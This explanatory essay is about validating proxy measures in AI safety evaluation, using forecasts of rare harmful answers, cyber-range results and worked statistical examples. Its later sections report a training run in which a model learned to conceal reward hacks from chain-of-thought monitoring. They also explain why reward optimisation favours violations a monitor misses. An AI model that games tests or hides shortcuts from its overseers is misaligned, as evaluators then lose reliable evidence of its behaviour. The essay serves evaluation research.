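The bound also covers only one attempt, while a real attacker could make many. The risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing each of four stages and can make 20 attempts in total, each at a single stage. Its chance of finishing is about 0.01 percent if each failure sends it back to the start, but 1.6 percent if it keeps every stage it has passed, because it then needs only four successes in 20 attempts.

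Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the Gemini record to calculate how many stage attempts an agent can make while its chance of finishing stays below 1 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both limits assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test. That assumption fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts.

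### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A chatbot may answer billions of queries a day, while safety tests often contain only hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that appear only at larger volumes. They estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each test query, rather than recording whether a single answer was harmful. A model that refuses a query in the test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to it.

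Their forecast uses only the ten test queries with the highest probabilities. It converts each probability p to a score and fits a straight line:

score = −ln(−ln p)

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries with at least that score, and a and b are the fitted numbers. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples. With a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same fraction, which is two-thirds in this invented example.

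| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest query | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 0.017 |

A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing, yet the probabilities show the risk growing.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries, not just the riskiest. In the table of average errors, 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten, and 2 means it was off by a factor of 100.

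| Forecast | Ten riskiest queries | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method based on the riskiest queries was clearly better, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Because 72 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal curve.

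In most of these tests, "harmful answer" meant one specific text or keyword, because the researchers could calculate its probability without generating answers. The forecasts therefore predicted this probability for a larger set of queries, not the number of harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, which came closer to counting harmful answers, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked each answer for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest success probability among the queries were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. They correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

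Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that assign the model a role, such as medical assistant. Their method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of a harmful choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the test sample made the model prefer the harmful choice, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

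These forecasts all assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who study a model's refusals and change their approach would break that assumption. The larger sets also had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test samples, so the forecasts' accuracy over billions of queries is unknown.

### Partial progress in simulated cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks they try to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

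| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 was the next-best model. No model before Mythos Preview had any completions, so only the steps could show which models were getting closer.

But Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes its three completed runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's 16. Judged by partial progress in failed runs, a model that could finish looked only slightly better than one that never had.

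Converting the average number of steps completed into a chance of finishing the attack is also difficult. If every step were equally hard, an average of 16 steps would imply that Opus 4.6 finished about 22 percent of its runs, and an average of 22 would imply that Mythos Preview finished about 46 percent. Both finished fewer. With only ten runs each, luck could explain the differences, but so could a few unusually hard steps late in the attack.

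About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower and had got stuck in the range's office network. An evaluator who concluded from that failure that the model was far from completing Cooling Tower would soon have been wrong.

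The token limit also affects these results. Models kept completing more steps as AISI raised it to 100 million tokens per attempt, so some failed runs may have stopped too early.

AISI has also tracked a measure that combines success rates on many shorter tasks. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The measure correctly indicated rapid progress but underestimated its speed. It was also close to its limit, because it included only six of the longest tasks and both models passed nearly all of them.

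AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 solves in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's count of zero did not predict this jump. To test whether partial progress would have predicted it, an analyst could use the steps that earlier models completed on each range to forecast the next models' completions before those models attempt it.

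## How should a proxy used in AI evaluation be validated?

An evaluator can validate a proxy by using it to predict results that were not used to compute it, then checking whether it predicts them better than simpler measures do. Hockey analysts test expected goals the same way. AI evaluators face three additional problems. Related models are not independent evidence, many scores mostly follow general capability, and developers may train their models to raise the proxy. The following procedure addresses the first two problems, and the third needs a separate test.

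1. Name the target, including who judges it.
2. Freeze the proxy before any target results come in.
3. Predict results on later or held-out tasks.
4. Compare the forecast with forecasts from the raw pass rate and from general capability.
5. Leave out whole model families when testing the forecast.
6. Report the uncertainty and the highest R² that any forecast could reach.
7. Repeat the test for each new generation of models.

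Predictive validity is one part of what psychologists call construct validity, which is how far a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, 31.2 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because most articles had a single main reviewer, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read.

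### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which coding agents write changes that the people who maintain a program would accept. All figures here are invented. Forty agents, five from each of eight model families, attempt 40 hard programming tasks. They pass 10 percent of the tasks on average, and the lasting differences between agents have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Luck adds a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the pass rate has a reliability of only 0.42.

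The evaluator therefore tries a progress score, the share of ten milestones that an agent reaches on each task. The milestones include reproducing the fault and finding the function that causes it. An agent that fails every task can still get a high progress score. The evaluator now has to check whether the score is a valid proxy.

### Name the target

Passing automated checks is a convenient target, but it may not be what users care about. The research group Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known programs. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

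The evaluation group METR (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the automated checks. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they did not know which changes were which. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34 percent would score 50 percent.

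Even after this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 points below pass rates. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem.

The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for such work could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. METR's gaps, 24.2 points with the correction and 34.9 without it, imply that the agents' changes passed the checks about 58 percent of the time and were accepted about 23 percent of the time. Given those rates, the corrected gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end of that range.

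If the gap between pass rate and acceptance rate were the same for every model, the pass rate would still rank them correctly. METR compared only five models, too few to show how well the two rankings agree. But it found that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, so the gap probably varies. The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, though METR considers this weak evidence. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

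These results may not apply to larger coding tasks. The human-written changes in this study averaged about 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison from 2025, which covered 18 tasks and one model. METR's own staff did the reviews in the earlier comparison. In the newer study, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents could not write acceptable code.

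*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses an outcome still closer to real work. It gave agents paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

That rise reduces how much a proxy could help. On 200 such projects, a 2.5 percent success rate means five successes, and the chance error of 1.1 points is almost half the score. At 41.3 percent, the chance error is 3.5 points, or about a twelfth of the score. A graded score could have distinguished between the weak agents of 2025 much better than a count of successes, but it can add less for agents that succeed often.

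In the worked example, the evaluator chooses maintainers' acceptance as the target and has each agent attempt 60 new tasks.

### Freeze the proxy and predict new results

Before the maintainers begin, the evaluator writes down the ten milestones, their weights, the prompt, the scaffold and the number of runs per task. If an AI judge decides whether an agent has reached a milestone, the evaluator also fixes the judge's version. Without these choices fixed in advance, the evaluator could try dozens of scores and keep the one that happened to fit. The graded scores that Patel and colleagues picked, for example, did worse on benchmarks they had not used to pick them.

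Small changes in how a test is run can also affect its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where the form of the answer affected the score. HELM's prompts included worked examples, while those of Desai and colleagues did not. The two studies shared only three models, so these correlations are very rough, but they are a good reason to keep the prompt fixed along with the formula.

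The 60 new tasks come from other projects and were written after the agents' training ended. Old tasks would be a weaker test because the agents may have seen them in training. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, a math benchmark, probably because the original questions were in the models' training data.

### Compare it with passes and with general capability

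A more capable model tends to do better at almost everything, so a new score may predict the target just because it reflects general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check this:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, and put every benchmark on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
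3. Use that sum as each model's capability score, and calculate its rank correlation with the benchmark in question.

Ren and colleagues used results from 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and the capability score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The score had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. Researchers often treat both as measures of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. Their correlations with the capability score were similar to the average correlation between the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.68.

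*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. The paper classes a safety benchmark's correlation with capability as low if it is below 0.40. A low correlation doesn't show that the benchmark is good, though, because a list of random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

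Desai and colleagues found similar problems in a newer set of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. One bias benchmark, BBQ, includes a passage about two people who often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The passage gives no other information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might name the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

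Benchmarks that shared a scoring format also tended to rank models alike, and format predicted this agreement better than the concept the benchmarks were supposed to measure. If the same AI judge graded both the milestones and the final code, the progress score could predict the target partly because the judge gave higher scores to a certain style. Having human maintainers grade the final code avoids that particular problem.

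A strong correlation with capability isn't necessarily a fault. Capable agents really do write better code, so the progress score and acceptance should both rise with capability. The evaluator needs to know whether progress improves a forecast that already includes it. Suppose the measures have these correlations across the 40 agents:

| | Pass rate | Capability | Progress score | Later acceptance |
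|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Capability | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Progress score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.64 |

Fitting a forecast with each set of predictors then gives these R² values:

| Predictors | R² for later acceptance |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.25 |
| Pass rate and progress score | 0.43 |
| Pass rate and capability | 0.41 |
| All three | 0.46 |

The progress score adds 0.18 to a forecast based on passes alone, but only 0.05 to one that also includes capability. Ordinary benchmarks already provided most of the information the score seemed to add about these agents. An evaluator who compared the score only with the pass rate would have missed this overlap.

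### Leave out families, and report the uncertainty

If the forecast errors for the five agents in each family correlate at 0.5, the 40 agents carry about as much information as 13 independent ones (40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). A random split would also put relatives of the test agents in the fitting data, so the forecast could succeed by relying on traits shared by one developer's models.

The evaluator instead fits the forecast to seven families, predicts the eighth, and repeats this until each family has been held out once. Suppose R² falls to 0.34 with pass rate and capability, and to 0.36 with the progress score included, so the progress score now adds 0.02.

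To put an interval around that gain, the evaluator repeats the whole analysis thousands of times, each time on eight families drawn at random with replacement. If a family is drawn more than once, all its copies must be left out together, or the same agents would appear in both the held-out set and the remaining data. Desai and colleagues also resampled whole families, but they had 31. With only eight, the interval is crude and could easily run from −0.06 to 0.10.

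The original gain of 0.05 is not statistically significant, even in a calculation that treats all 40 agents as independent. Its t is about 1.7, and significance requires about 2.0. In the same calculation, the gain of 0.18 over passes alone is significant, with a t of about 3.4.

The evaluator also has to allow for luck in the target. If maintainers accept 30 percent of the changes on average, the chance error over 60 tasks is 5.9 points. With lasting differences of 10 points between agents, acceptance has a reliability of 0.74, which is the highest R² any forecast could reach. The best forecast for new families has an R² of 0.36, about half that maximum.

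Noisy reviewers can lower this ceiling. METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of changes that their projects had once accepted, but rated about 85 percent of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. Some rejections were evidently over small matters of taste. Dividing every model's acceptance rate by 0.68 corrects the overall level, but it doesn't make the rates more reliable, because it enlarges the random differences between models as much as the real ones. Using more tasks or more reviewers per change would improve reliability.

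Based on these invented results, the progress score is a useful replacement for the pass rate when an agent has no capability score. If the agent already has one, the evaluator has no good evidence that measuring progress is worth the effort.

### Repeat the test for each generation

Desai and colleagues separately analyzed 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and their main findings held in both groups. This is encouraging, but an evaluator can't assume that another proxy will be as stable. The newest model in METR's 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may have a different gap between passing and acceptance.

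Suppose the next generation of agents in the example passes half of the 40 hard tasks, with lasting differences of 15 points. The chance error is then 7.9 points, and the pass rate's reliability rises from 0.42 to 0.78. Most agents now reach nine or ten milestones, so the progress score hardly separates them. The evaluator should go back to counting passes, or define harder milestones and validate those from the beginning. A new generation may also be better at recognizing tests, which could change how any test score relates to real use.

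### Improving the proxy may not improve the target

So far, the evaluator has only used the progress score to forecast. A developer might also train agents to raise it, but accurate forecasts don't show that raising the score would raise acceptance. Medical researchers have studied the same problem with their own proxies for decades.

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measure that replaces the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers testing statins, which lower cholesterol, may measure the thickness of an artery wall in the neck instead of waiting for heart attacks. People with thicker walls may have more heart attacks, but that doesn't prove a drug that thins the wall prevents them. The drug might thin the wall without affecting the cause of the heart attacks, or it might have a harmful side effect that the measurement misses.

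In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains, a trial that tests for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions, which a developer could translate as follows:

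1. The training change affects the target.
2. It affects the proxy.
3. The target depends on the proxy.
4. Among agents with the same proxy score, those with and without the training change do equally well on the target.

A strong correlation supports only the third condition. Suppose each extra 10 points of progress goes with 5 more points of acceptance across the original 40 agents, and a developer then trains one agent on the milestones.

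| | Progress score | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% |
| Forecast after training | 70% | 40% |
| Actual result after training | 70% | 31% |

The agent learned to reproduce faults and open the right files, but its repairs hardly improved. Other agents with a progress score of 70 have an acceptance rate of 40 percent, so the fourth condition fails. The forecast was reasonable for agents whose developers had ignored the milestones, but it was badly wrong for this agent.

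Prentice's fourth condition is extremely strict because it requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's entire effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in theory but of limited use in practice. A marker can also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another, so validating an AI evaluation proxy for one training method would not validate it for another.

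A more practical test compares the proxy with the target across many training changes. For each change, the developer measures the gain in both, using separate tasks so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both measurements. If larger gains in the proxy reliably go with larger gains in the target, the developer has some reason to use the proxy to choose among similar changes. Provenzano's collection of online experiments allows this kind of comparison for websites.

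*DataDecide* comes close to such a test for language models. Magnusson and colleagues changed the training text while using the same set of model sizes, so their results show that graded scores can help predict the effect of a real choice of training text. But nobody had selected the text to raise those scores. A developer who did so would need a new test, because that is a different kind of change.

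### A proxy that failed under training

Google has published an example of training that made a proxy misleading. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search this text for signs of "reward hacks", which are shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

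Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacks became 26 percent more common. If those features rose in proportion to the hacks themselves, the figures work out like this:

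| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words related to hacking | 100 | 39 |
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

An evaluator who counted the words would have reported a large improvement while the behavior got worse. Unmentioned hacks rose about fourfold. Someone reading the reasoning could have found 89 percent of the hacks at the start of the run but only 64 percent by the end, so a validation done at the start would no longer have applied.

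The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. The rise in hacks is an estimate from features of the solutions, not a count of confirmed cases. But in a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, words related to hacking stayed at about the same level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the penalized run. Google gives the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

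Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why a penalty can have this effect. An agent earns a reward for completing a task and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Breaking the rule pays whenever

extra reward from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose breaking the rule earns an extra reward of 0.3 and the penalty if detected is 2. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.4, so following the rule yields more reward on average. If training makes violations harder to detect and the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected penalty drops to 0.2, which is less than the extra reward for breaking the rule. A better monitor raises the chance of detection, but Baum argues that further training may lower it again.

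Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic involving the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning. It argues that these accidents can give a misleading picture of how well a model behaves, and that later models may inherit the problem if developers train them on earlier models' reasoning. It adds that Anthropic's claims about risk don't currently rely much on the chain of thought.

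Hockey teams may have weakened Corsi by taking extra shots to raise it, but training an AI on a proxy can weaken the proxy far more, because training rewards whatever raises the score over a huge number of attempts. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the proxy out of training and regularly checking it against a measure that developers have not used. In Google's case, the solutions themselves provided such a check on the reasoning.

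### When the real outcome comes too late

Evaluators can't always wait for the outcome a proxy is meant to predict. If they want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, they can't validate the proxy against successful attacks. Other outcomes, such as the cost of maintaining AI-written code over five years, are known only after the model is obsolete. Critics can fairly object that the procedure works best when mistakes are least serious.

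One reply is to validate against a nearer target. Maintainers can review code within days, and agents can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. But a strong link from the proxy to the nearer target, and another from there to the real outcome, don't guarantee a strong link overall. If the two correlations are a and b, the correlation between proxy and outcome lies between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

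If a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with a nearer target, and that target has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, the correlation between the proxy and the outcome could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. If both correlations are 0.5, it could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so the proxy might even be negatively correlated with the outcome. A nearer target is therefore much more convincing when there is separate evidence for how it leads to the outcome, such as records of past attacks that followed the same steps.

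Staged deployment provides real outcomes sooner. A developer first gives a model to a limited group, watches what happens and widens access if the forecasts prove accurate. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes restricted access for trusted users and monitoring after launch. A stage with too few uses can miss rare harms. If a model causes a certain harm once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 1,000 uses has only a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while one with 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. Trusted users may also behave differently from attackers. A developer can't use this method for a harm that would be intolerable even once.

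The evaluator can also state how wrong the forecast might be and base the decision on the worst plausible case. For example, Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Someone who uses their method and forecasts one in a million should consider whether one in 20,000 would still be acceptable. A forecast that extrapolates further from its sample than theirs needs a wider margin.
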